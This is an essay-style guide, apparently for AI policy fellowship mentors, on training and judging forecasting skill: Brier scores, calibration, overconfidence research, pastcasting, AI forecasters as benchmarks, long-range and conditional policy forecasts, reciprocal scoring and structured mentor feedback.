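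A forecast can miss because the mentee misread the question, trusted a bad figure or underestimated demand for AI. These errors need different remedies, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. A mentee could therefore log the cause of each miss, using these categories and others such as ignoring how often similar things happen, getting the event right but the date wrong, and failing to update. The list also has to include bad luck, though a mentee who blames it for every miss will learn little. Correct forecasts are worth reviewing too, since some will have come true for reasons the mentee never considered.

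A mentor can also grade the reasons for a forecast before any question resolves. RAND, a policy research organisation, ran a student contest with Metaculus on 21 policy questions, including coup risk in Africa and Russia's economic growth. The contest gave some prizes for accuracy and others for comments that explained what could drive the outcomes and how that should affect the forecasts.

### The Brier score

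The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, and its formula is short:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *f* is the forecast, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose a mentee gives 0.3 to an event that does not happen, 0.8 to one that does, and 0.9 to one that does not:

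$$\frac{(0.3-0)^2 + (0.8-1)^2 + (0.9-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.09+0.04+0.81}{3} \approx 0.313$$

The mentee leaned the right way on two of the three questions but would have scored better, at 0.25, by always saying 50%. The confident miss accounts for 86% of the mentee's total. If the mentee had said 0.7 instead of 0.9 on that question, the average would have been 0.207.

A little algebra shows why an honest forecast scores best. If an event's true probability is *p*, a forecast of *f* scores on average

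$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

Nobody can avoid the first term, which comes from chance. The second is smallest when the forecaster states the true probability, and it stays small for small errors. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, Joseph Matveyenko recalls worrying as a beginner about whether something was 30% or 40% likely. Mistaking one for the other adds 0.01 to the score on average. Calling a 40% event 90% likely adds 0.25, so a beginner's time is better spent looking for large errors than worrying about ten percentage points.

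A good score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Suppose 20 AI bills are before state legislatures and four pass. Ana gives every bill 20%. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell the bills apart, and she scores 0.16. Ben gives 90% to five bills, of which three pass, and 10% to the other fifteen, of which one passes. He is badly overconfident about his favourites but scores better, at 0.13, because he has a fair idea of which bills are likely to pass.

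Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score in a way that separates these skills. Group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. With *n*ₖ forecasts of *f*ₖ in group *k*, a share *ō*ₖ of that group's events happening, and a share *ō* of all events happening,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

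The three terms measure calibration error, discrimination and the variability of the events. Ben's score is 0.023 − 0.053 + 0.160 = 0.130. If he learned to say 60% and 7% where he now says 90% and 10%, the first term would fall almost to zero and his score would fall to about 0.107, without any more knowledge of legislatures. Calibration practice would not improve Ana's score, so she needs to learn which bills pass.

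### How much of a score is luck

Take a forecaster who says 80% every time and is perfectly calibrated. Four times in five the event happens and she scores 0.04, and otherwise she scores 0.64. Her long-run average is 0.16, and her individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.24. After 25 independent questions, the standard error of her average is

$$\frac{0.24}{\sqrt{25}} = 0.048.$$

Two people with this skill could therefore easily finish a fellowship with scores of 0.11 and 0.21. About one time in twenty, this faultless forecaster would score worse than someone who always said 50%. Scores are even noisier when several questions depend on the same event, such as three about one committee.

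Small batches of forecasts are just as unreliable for checking calibration. Cotra listed five things she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, gave each about 80%, and said she expected to get four right. If each had exactly an 80% chance and the five were independent, she would still get three or fewer right 26% of the time.

Good forecasting can earn a worse score on a single question. One Good Judgment Project question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Because the trained teams had followed good forecasting practice, they scored worse than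 untrained people working alone, 1.44 to 1.31 on an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow, which would not be impressive. Comparing people on the same questions controls for difficulty and removes some of the luck. Suppose a rival says 70% on each of the 25 questions where the calibrated forecaster says 80%. An unexpected outcome worsens both scores, so the standard error of the gap between them is only 0.016, a third of the 0.048 for the calibrated forecaster's score alone. But the true gap is 0.01, so even this comparison can't reliably identify the better forecaster. A mentor can use a mentee's score after a single fellowship to catch gross errors, but should not use it to rank people.

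### Officials who were too sure

The most common gross error is probably overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four military education programmes in Canada, Europe and the United States, and about three-quarters were serving officers. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

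When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they had some ability to tell true statements from false ones, but they lost the benefit by being overconfident. 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. A random group who used phrases such as "almost certain" instead of numbers was also overconfident, and 32% of the statements they called almost certain were false.

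The officials also found it easier to believe a statement than to doubt it. Friedman asked some of them, for example, whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. A mentee can test for this by writing down on Monday the chance that a bill passes, and on Thursday the chance that it fails, without looking back at the first answer.

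Friedman then tested a brief remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better with less certainty, along with a graph of their results. The officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not get the explanation. The improvement was a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 91% of it came from stating less extreme probabilities.

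That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but even the trained group scored worse than 0.25. The officials took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the following week. They also answered quickly, with less effort than they would put into a real decision, and most of the statements were about present facts. They were even more overconfident on the 2,546 answers that were forecasts, though those questions may have been harder.

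Friedman advises treating something that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. This suits only people who are overconfident, as his officials were. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious. If an event has a 90% chance, cutting the forecast to 60% worsens the expected score by 0.09. A mentee should therefore check their own record before correcting their forecasts. If the record covers only a handful of questions, a modest correction is safer than Friedman's large one.

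### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project tested forecasting training by having people forecast real events over months. In the first year, it randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which combined three training conditions (none, scenario thinking, or probability) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team). The training took about 45 minutes. The probability version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends with care, and watch for overconfidence.

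Trained forecasters were more accurate in both of the years that Mellers and colleagues report. These are average scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, for questions open at least a month:

| Group | Forecasts in first week | Forecasts in last week |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
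| Year 1, team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, team, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Training helped a little, working in a team helped more by the last week, and forecasting closer to the deadline helped most. The score of an untrained person working alone fell from 0.44 to 0.31 as the deadline approached and news came in. A mentee who compares October's scores with December's should therefore use forecasts made equally far from their deadlines, because scores can improve just from forecasting later. Among the second year's teams, training made no difference in the last week, and the trained teams did slightly worse in the first week. Some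 of the people counted as untrained had taken the scenario course the year before, which may have narrowed the gap.

The project ran the experiment for four years, and the training never took more than an hour. Among people who worked alone, probability training improved scores by 10% in the first year and by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three. These figures include only forecasters who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so they apply to people who persist. The gains are also small compared with the noise in one person's record. For the forecaster who always says 80%, a 10% gain is 0.016, and she would need to answer 225 questions to bring her standard error down to that level. A mentor can be fairly confident that the training is worth an hour but will not be able to see the benefit in any particular mentee.

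In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which lessons they had used in each explanation. Comparing an event with similar past events was associated with better scores, but using the political science lessons, such as working out who the key players are and what international norms require, was not. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the forecasters chose which lessons to use on which questions. Still, it gives policy people, who tend to know a lot about the key players, reason to doubt that this knowledge will improve their forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, calls the training experiment especially compelling, and it commissioned a calibration game for its staff that anyone can now play.

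### Which feedback helps

Forecasters learn less from scores alone than one might hope. The Good Judgment Project's returning forecasters had spent a season with clear questions, Brier scores and leaderboards, but the following year they were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. A forecaster can't work out from a Brier score of 0.21 what to do differently, and a single outcome is hardly more useful, because events forecast at 70% should fail to happen about three times in ten.

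Feedback about a pattern across many judgements is more promising. In classic calibration training, people make a batch of probability judgements, see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and then make another batch. Laboratory studies have found that repeated feedback improves both calibration and discrimination, although most of the studies lasted only one session. Friedman also cites an experiment by Megan Kelly and David Mandel in which intelligence analysts became more accurate after a six-video course.

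By contrast, telling people that a bias exists has usually been the least effective method. Friedman's two-minute explanation seems to be an exception. It may have worked because it gave officials the direction and size of the error made by people like them, along with advice on correcting it. Or it may only have been a reminder that was still fresh when the survey started.

For a mentee, the closest thing to calibration training is a small table that compares forecast probabilities with how often the events happened, filled in after every 25 resolved questions or so. The table needs wide bands, perhaps 0–20%, 20–40% and so on, because narrower ones will hold only two or three forecasts each. If only half of the events in the top band happened, the mentee's forecasts in that band were too high. General-knowledge quizzes can fill the table in an afternoon, but they involve none of the research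 that goes into a forecast. Neither method does much for discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Colleagues' written reasons for their forecasts are probably the best guide there, because they show which facts the mentee missed.

### Pastcasting

Pastcasting means forecasting questions that have already resolved, without knowing the answers. *Introducing Pastcasting* presents a free tool that puts the user at a date before the question resolved and provides a search engine designed to hide anything published later. The tool immediately scores the forecast against the crowd's forecast from that date, so a user who matches the crowd gets zero. Its makers say that live questions with short deadlines often feel unimportant, and that live scoring rewards people for reacting first to the news. With pastcasting, a mentee can practise on a question that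 took two years to resolve and get a score the same day.

Companies that build AI forecasters use the method for similar reasons. FutureSearch (2026) points out that a live tournament season has only a few hundred questions, and that the news and competitors change between seasons, so nobody can rerun last quarter's tournament with a different approach.

Pastcasting fails if knowledge of the answer influences the forecast, which happens easily. A mentee in December 2026 who knows that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 can't pastcast whether he would sign it. Fischhoff's hindsight experiments showed that trying to ignore a known answer doesn't help much.

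A milder version of the problem affects questions whose answers the mentee never knew. In a comment on *Introducing Pastcasting*, one user wrote that he often based his starting estimates on what he knew in the present and that they "were wrong in strange ways". Someone who has lived through 2026 will find it hard to work out what would have been a sensible estimate in 2023 of how soon a legislature would take up AI agents.

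Search engines also leak later information, even with a date filter. Researchers tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions and found that leaks were common among the 38,879 pages it returned. Newspapers update old articles, websites show links to newer stories beside old ones, and the date on a page is often wrong. The absence of news can also be a clue. An AI model got a Brier score of 0.10 with leaked pages and 0.24 with clean ones, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. A mentee who pastcasts with an ordinary search engine could get a similarly inflated score and mistake it for skill.

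The safest approach is to give forecasters only a saved set of evidence. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test for AI forecasters, built by FutureSearch, with 1,907 resolved questions and a stored copy of the web, so that the forecasters can't look up the answers. On a smaller scale, a mentor could choose ten obscure bills from state legislatures in 2023, save the committee documents available on a chosen date, and give them to the mentee to use without internet access. Before forecasting, the mentee should reject any bill that seems familiar. These scores belong in a separate log from the live ones, because information about the outcomes may still have leaked.

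### AI forecasts as an instant comparison

A mentee can now get a strong second opinion on a forecast from a bot, without waiting for the question to resolve or finding a superforecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest contest between ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (*p* = 0.935). They had won by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

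Other comparisons give similar results, including the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The leaders are mostly specialised systems, but he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, however, the team lost to the professionals by 12 points, so a mentee should use one strong forecaster, or a few, as a benchmark.

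Suppose the mentee gives a bill a 70% chance of a hearing and the AI gives it 35%. If the AI's number is right, the mentee's Brier score on this question will be worse by (0.70 − 0.35)² ≈ 0.12 on average, a large error that is better to learn about in May than in December. The mentee can then read the AI's reasons to find out why the forecasts differ. Perhaps the committee's calendar is already full. Or the AI's forecast may leave out something that the chair's staff told the mentee last week, in which case the mentee should stay at 70%. Over a few dozen questions, the average squared gap between the mentee's first forecasts and the AI's is a steadier signal than the Brier score, because it doesn't depend on how the events turn out. But it measures agreement with the AI, so a mentee could also lower it by adopting the AI's mistakes.

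A mentee who asks the AI first and copies its answer gets no practice at forecasting. The Brier score will be excellent, but it will measure the AI's skill, and nobody will be able to tell from the log whether the mentee could have reached that number or noticed if it had been wrong. Just looking at the AI's answer first can do nearly as much damage, because people tend to stay close to a number they have seen. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason, and the mentee likewise needs to forecast before seeing the AI's number. The mentee records the first forecast and its reasons in the dated log before opening the AI, then enters the AI's number in a second column and the revised forecast in a third. If the third column always matches the second, the mentee is no longer making their own forecasts.

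The comparison is also least reliable for the claim that matters most to the memo, the mentee's forecast that a near-miss law would double the chance of published findings. This is a conditional forecast, which Alexander lists first among the tasks on which nobody yet knows how well AI does. An AI's agreement with it should therefore count for much less than its agreement about a hearing date.

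## Whether forecasting skill carries over to policy judgement

Suppose a mentee finishes the fellowship with an excellent Brier score on 50 questions about things like committee hearings and filing dates. The mentor wants to know whether the score is a reason to trust the mentee's forecasts for 2030, or the policy recommendation that depends on them.

A good forecasting record is at least some reason to trust the mentee's next 50 short-term forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, analyses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and describes forecasting skill as a stable trait, since people with good records tended to keep them. But a policy recommendation usually requires looking further ahead than a tournament question does, and it depends on what the policy would cause. Either difference may prevent forecasting skill from carrying over.

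### Short-term accuracy and views about 2100

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Some questions were about the next few years, and others were about how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the results for the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by 2025.

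Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

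The superforecasters had better general records than the experts but did worse on AI, the subject that matters most to an AI governance researcher. The experts may have understood AI better, but part of their advantage may have come from a general optimism about technology that happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there it made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

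Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or numbers that move slowly, which such algorithms predict well. A mentee can add a "no change" forecast to the log for every question. If it scores as well as the mentee's own forecasts, the mentee's good score mostly reflects easy questions.

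The institute then compared each person's short-term accuracy with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A smaller survey of AI forecasts had a similar result. In a comment on Abramovitch's *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), its organiser reports that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Cotra finished third, but the organiser thinks some people have read too much into her rank, given how few questions the survey had.

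The institute found that people with more accurate short-term forecasts did not differ, on average, from everyone else in their views about 2100, so neither side in the argument about AI risk can claim that better forecasters favour it. The institute could only compare views, because nobody knows yet which ones are right. This null result therefore does not show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions.

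Even that conclusion is a little shaky, because luck in the short-term scores pushes any correlation towards zero. If *r* is the correlation between true skill and a person's views, and a share *q* of the variation in scores comes from skill, the correlation that researchers observe is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{q}.$$

With *r* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.25, the observed correlation is 0.15, which is roughly the smallest that would be significant with 169 people. Nearly all the participants were also skilled, so their skill varied less. And a correlation detects only a shift in one direction. If half of the weaker forecasters put the risk too high and half too low, greater skill would bring estimates to the middle without changing the average. To test for that, one would have to check whether the most accurate participants agree more closely with one another.

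The next group of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight, a horizon closer to what a policy researcher needs.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Good evidence on longer forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy notes that many old forecasts are too imprecise to grade, and that the data needed to check the others may no longer exist. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-educated forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked where borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

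On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others. Always giving the overall frequency of such events would have scored nearly 0.08, so both groups had some foresight. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy on borders also fell faster as the forecasts reached further ahead.

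The samples were tiny, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only nine of them were specialists on borders. They spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers had deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give them a fair chance. Still, the study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, and it suggests that subject knowledge improves forecasts in some areas and not in others. Forecasting which countries will be able to train frontier models may be more like the nuclear questions, since both depend on equipment that takes years to build. Forecasting which governments will regulate them may be more like the border questions, though both comparisons are guesses that nobody has tested.

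In 1997 the study's nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one, at 0.85 to the others' 0.73 (lower is better). This is a problem for anyone who works on rare disasters, because when no disaster occurs, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability score best, whether or not they judged the risk correctly.

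A mentee can check one part of a long-range forecast without waiting for any outcome. If the probability of an event is *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their probabilities for longer periods by less than this calculation implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. The risk from a fast-changing technology is unlikely to stay constant, but a mentee who gives 10% for five years and 12% for 25 should be able to explain why they expect most of the risk in the first five years.

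### Predicting what a policy will do

The mentee must also forecast a policy's effect in the memo. Researchers have plenty of data on such forecasts from randomised experiments, which measure a policy's effect by comparing people who got it with people who did not. The researchers ask academics to predict the results before they are known.

Averages of many experts' forecasts do well. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 treatments in one experiment. The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

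Individuals do much worse. For *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments on interventions such as psychotherapy and information campaigns. When the academics compared two policies, only 65% picked the one with the larger effect, against 50% expected by chance. By the formula in the first section, a mentor would need about 85 verdicts to tell a mentee with this level of skill from one who is guessing.

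*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) has the broadest sample, with 53,298 forecasts on 100 projects, 66 of which have results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average. Experts in a project's field were no more accurate than other academics, and people who were more confident were less accurate. Some people did well across several studies, so predicting effects does seem to be a skill, but a mentor can't identify who has it by asking people how sure they are.

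The mentee recorded a 60% chance that findings would be published with the near-miss law and a 30% chance without it. Given this evidence, the mentee should probably narrow that gap before showing anyone the estimates, then average them with those of several colleagues. For experiments, DellaVigna and Vivalt similarly recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records. The projects came from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of studies' results. A mentee could practise by forecasting the results of such studies and then learning the measured effect of each intervention. This is closer to policy advice than guessing hearing dates, but it is still a large step away, because nobody can randomly assign an incident-reporting law to half of a state's AI developers.

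### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

At least one of the mentee's two forecasts about published findings will never resolve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score such forecasts. An organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

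The questions are about what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This stipulation serves the same purpose as the coin toss in the decision record.

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for accuracy prizes, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest had only a lottery. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group on a second measure, which took in the whole range of each forecast. So people seem to try about as hard to match experts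 as to be accurate, at least when everyone can look up the same facts.

They then used the method on real policy in August 2020, when two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American deaths each of 13 COVID-19 policies would prevent. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters' median estimate for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two skilled groups can therefore agree closely and still share a large error. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

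The method can also reward conformity. In a simple version of the researchers' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*. If she believes the true answer is *t* and expects the other group to say *m*, her best report is

$$f = \frac{\alpha t + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

Suppose the mentee believes there is a 60% chance that the law would lead to published findings, expects the other group to say 40%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. The mentee will report 45%. The pull towards the other group's forecast is strongest when someone has noticed something everyone else has missed, which is when the others most need to hear it. After the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only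 15%.

Private information causes the same problem. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams mostly solve it, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. In a fellowship with five people on the other team, that chance is 59%. A mentee who has just heard something useful from the chair's staff would do better to leave it out.

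A fellowship can keep most of the benefit by asking mentees for both their own estimate and a prediction of the other group's median. The organiser scores only the prediction. When the two differ, the mentee has to explain what the other group is missing, which gives the mentor a specific claim to examine.

### The expert panel as a comparison

A small fellowship may not have access to a second skilled group, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a partial substitute. For this panel, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public about AI since June 2025, usually once a month. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. A mentee writing about employment, for example, can compare an assumption with the median expert's forecast that generative AI will assist 18% of American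 work hours in 2030.

The spread of forecasts is often more informative than the median. Experts were asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered by AI. The most optimistic quarter forecast 50% or more, and the least optimistic quarter 10% or less. A memo whose argument holds only if the share reaches 50% depends on a minority view, and its author ought to say so. The panel also repeats some questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the first comparison of earlier and later answers, for a question from the summer of 2025.

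The exact wording of the questions matters a great deal. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would, among other things, outcompete any human software engineer. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) pointed out that this is a vote share, and that one can't derive a probability from it. A respondent who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and would be obvious to everyone if it came, could reasonably answer either 20%, the expected vote share, or zero, the most likely one. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, so any memo that repeats the original claim misreports the experts' answers.

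In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it also hopes to find the panel's most accurate forecasters and "see what they believe about other topics". Its own tournament gives reason to doubt how informative this will be.

### Whether forecasting is worth a policy researcher's time

Some researchers think policy advice is fundamentally prediction. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe beliefs about the future as the foundation of policy decisions, from raising the minimum wage to making a trade deal with China. On this view, the mentee's memo already contains a forecast that the near-miss law will do some good, and stating it as a number only makes it easier to criticise.

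Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, thinks forecasting has failed by its own standards. He estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent close to $100 million on it, and he can't find decisions that it has demonstrably improved. He also thinks forecasting is a trap for clever people, because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work. Other critics think AI policy researchers should spend more time meeting officials and preparing plans for a sudden change in political will.

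Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, replied to Abramovitch that much of the institute's influence on governments and AI companies is confidential. His public examples include a grant-maker's call for better AI benchmarks, which the 2022 tournament partly inspired. This shows that someone used the forecasts, but not that the forecasts improved the decision. Rosenberg's comparison with think-tank research is stronger, because the effects of that research are just as hard to measure. Rejecting forecasting for its lack of proven results would mean rejecting most AI governance research as well.

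Even if all advice contains predictions, critics can object that tournaments train people to make the wrong ones. The mentee's memo depends on what a law would cause, and predicting hearing dates well is weak evidence that someone can judge that. Rosenberg himself says the field has not yet solved how to fit conditional policy forecasts to what decision-makers need. Ordinary forecasts are also becoming easier to get, now that AI models have roughly caught up with superforecasters. A chair's staff can tell the mentee which decision is actually open, information that no forecasting platform has.

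But time with decision-makers doesn't by itself produce good judgement. The national security officials Friedman studied had spent their careers close to such decisions and were still badly overconfident. Friendly meetings would not have revealed their overconfidence to them.

For a beginner, a couple of hours of forecasting a week is probably worth it, mainly because it exposes gross overconfidence. Once the mentee's record looks reasonable, an afternoon with committee staff is likely to improve the memo more than another 50 forecasting questions would. The mentee can also forecast the meeting by writing down beforehand which objections the staff might raise and how likely each is, then scoring the list that evening.

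## Judgement by mentors, peers and officials

A mentee needs readers to judge whether a memo's argument is coherent and whether anyone could act on it, because forecast scores show little about either. Readers' comments on drafts arrive within days and can cover anything from the choice of question to the last paragraph, so they are probably the most useful feedback in a fellowship. But the comments are opinions, mostly from people who learned the work without finding out whether their own advice was right.

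### Who reads the work, and when

Mentor time is scarce. In the policy stream that Banerjee offers at MATS, a research fellowship, a mentee gets one to two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. Over twelve weeks, that is 12 to 24 hours for choosing a question, going through the evidence and discussing several drafts, so other people have to help. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* gave each fellow a supervisor, a research manager to help choose a project and format, and a series of work-in-progress meetings. Even if research managers know little about a mentee's topic, such as incident reporting, they can notice that the mentee has spent three weeks on the background section.

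In the first week, a mentee who presents one project idea to a mentor will mostly get polite interest. A better approach is to write down ten ideas and ask the mentor to rank the best three, because the mentor then has to reveal which ones seem weak. Choosing a question is the hardest skill to learn from experience, and this is about the quickest way to get feedback on it.

Around the second week, the mentee can send a one- or two-page outline to about ten outsiders, such as a lawyer who has worked on reporting rules or a former regulator. The covering note should state how long the outline takes to read and what the mentee wants to know, for instance whether a state agency could enforce a fifteen-day deadline. People who get a vaguer request tend to correct the spelling instead of commenting on the substance. If an outsider finds a fatal objection at this stage, the mentee loses two weeks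 of work instead of the ten they would lose with a finished draft.

Later, mentees read each other's drafts. Most of them can't judge whether the near-miss clause is legally sound, but they can tell the author where they got lost. This is useful because the chair's staff may know no more about frontier models than the mentees do.

### Predicting the mentor's objections

In *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Chris Olah suggests asking a respected mentor to rate each of your research ideas from 1 to 10, then discussing the ones on which you disagree. He calls the mentor's opinion "a cheap proxy" for testing an idea properly, which often takes months. You can learn more from the ratings by predicting them first.

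Before a meeting about the near-miss memo, the mentee writes down the rating they expect, say 7, and three objections the mentor might raise, with a probability for each: the definition of a near miss is too broad (80%), a federal law could override the bill (60%), and small developers would struggle with the cost (40%). The mentor reads the draft and writes down a rating and the three most serious objections before seeing the mentee's predictions.

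Suppose the mentor gives the memo a 5. The first objection is on both lists, but the mentee missed the mentor's other two: the state agency has nobody who could analyse the reports, and the memo doesn't explain why the chair should act before California publishes its first annual report. The mentee's Brier score for the three predictions is 0.19, which looks respectable but leaves out the two missed objections. Those are the ones to study, because the mentee may realise, for example, that they read every statute on the subject and never looked at an agency's budget, which is easy to put right in the next memo. If the mentee still thinks an objection is mistaken, they write down what evidence would settle it.

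Klein and Borders (2016) tested a similar exercise in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York's fire department, devised the original version to train firefighters. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points for them to rank the possible actions and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the actions and why, and write down what the experts noticed that they had missed. Klein and Borders adapted the method to teach American troops how to deal with civilians. In a study of 59 Marines, those who trained for three hours matched the experts' rankings 28% better than a control group. In another study, of 30 soldiers, one hour of training led to a 21% improvement.

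The experts did not have to be present, which matters when a mentor has two hours a week. Two or three mentors could write their objections to an old memo once, and a fellowship could reuse them with every new group. The mentors should include the points on which they disagree. When Hintze's experts could not agree, he added a minority view so that trainees would not think there was only one right answer.

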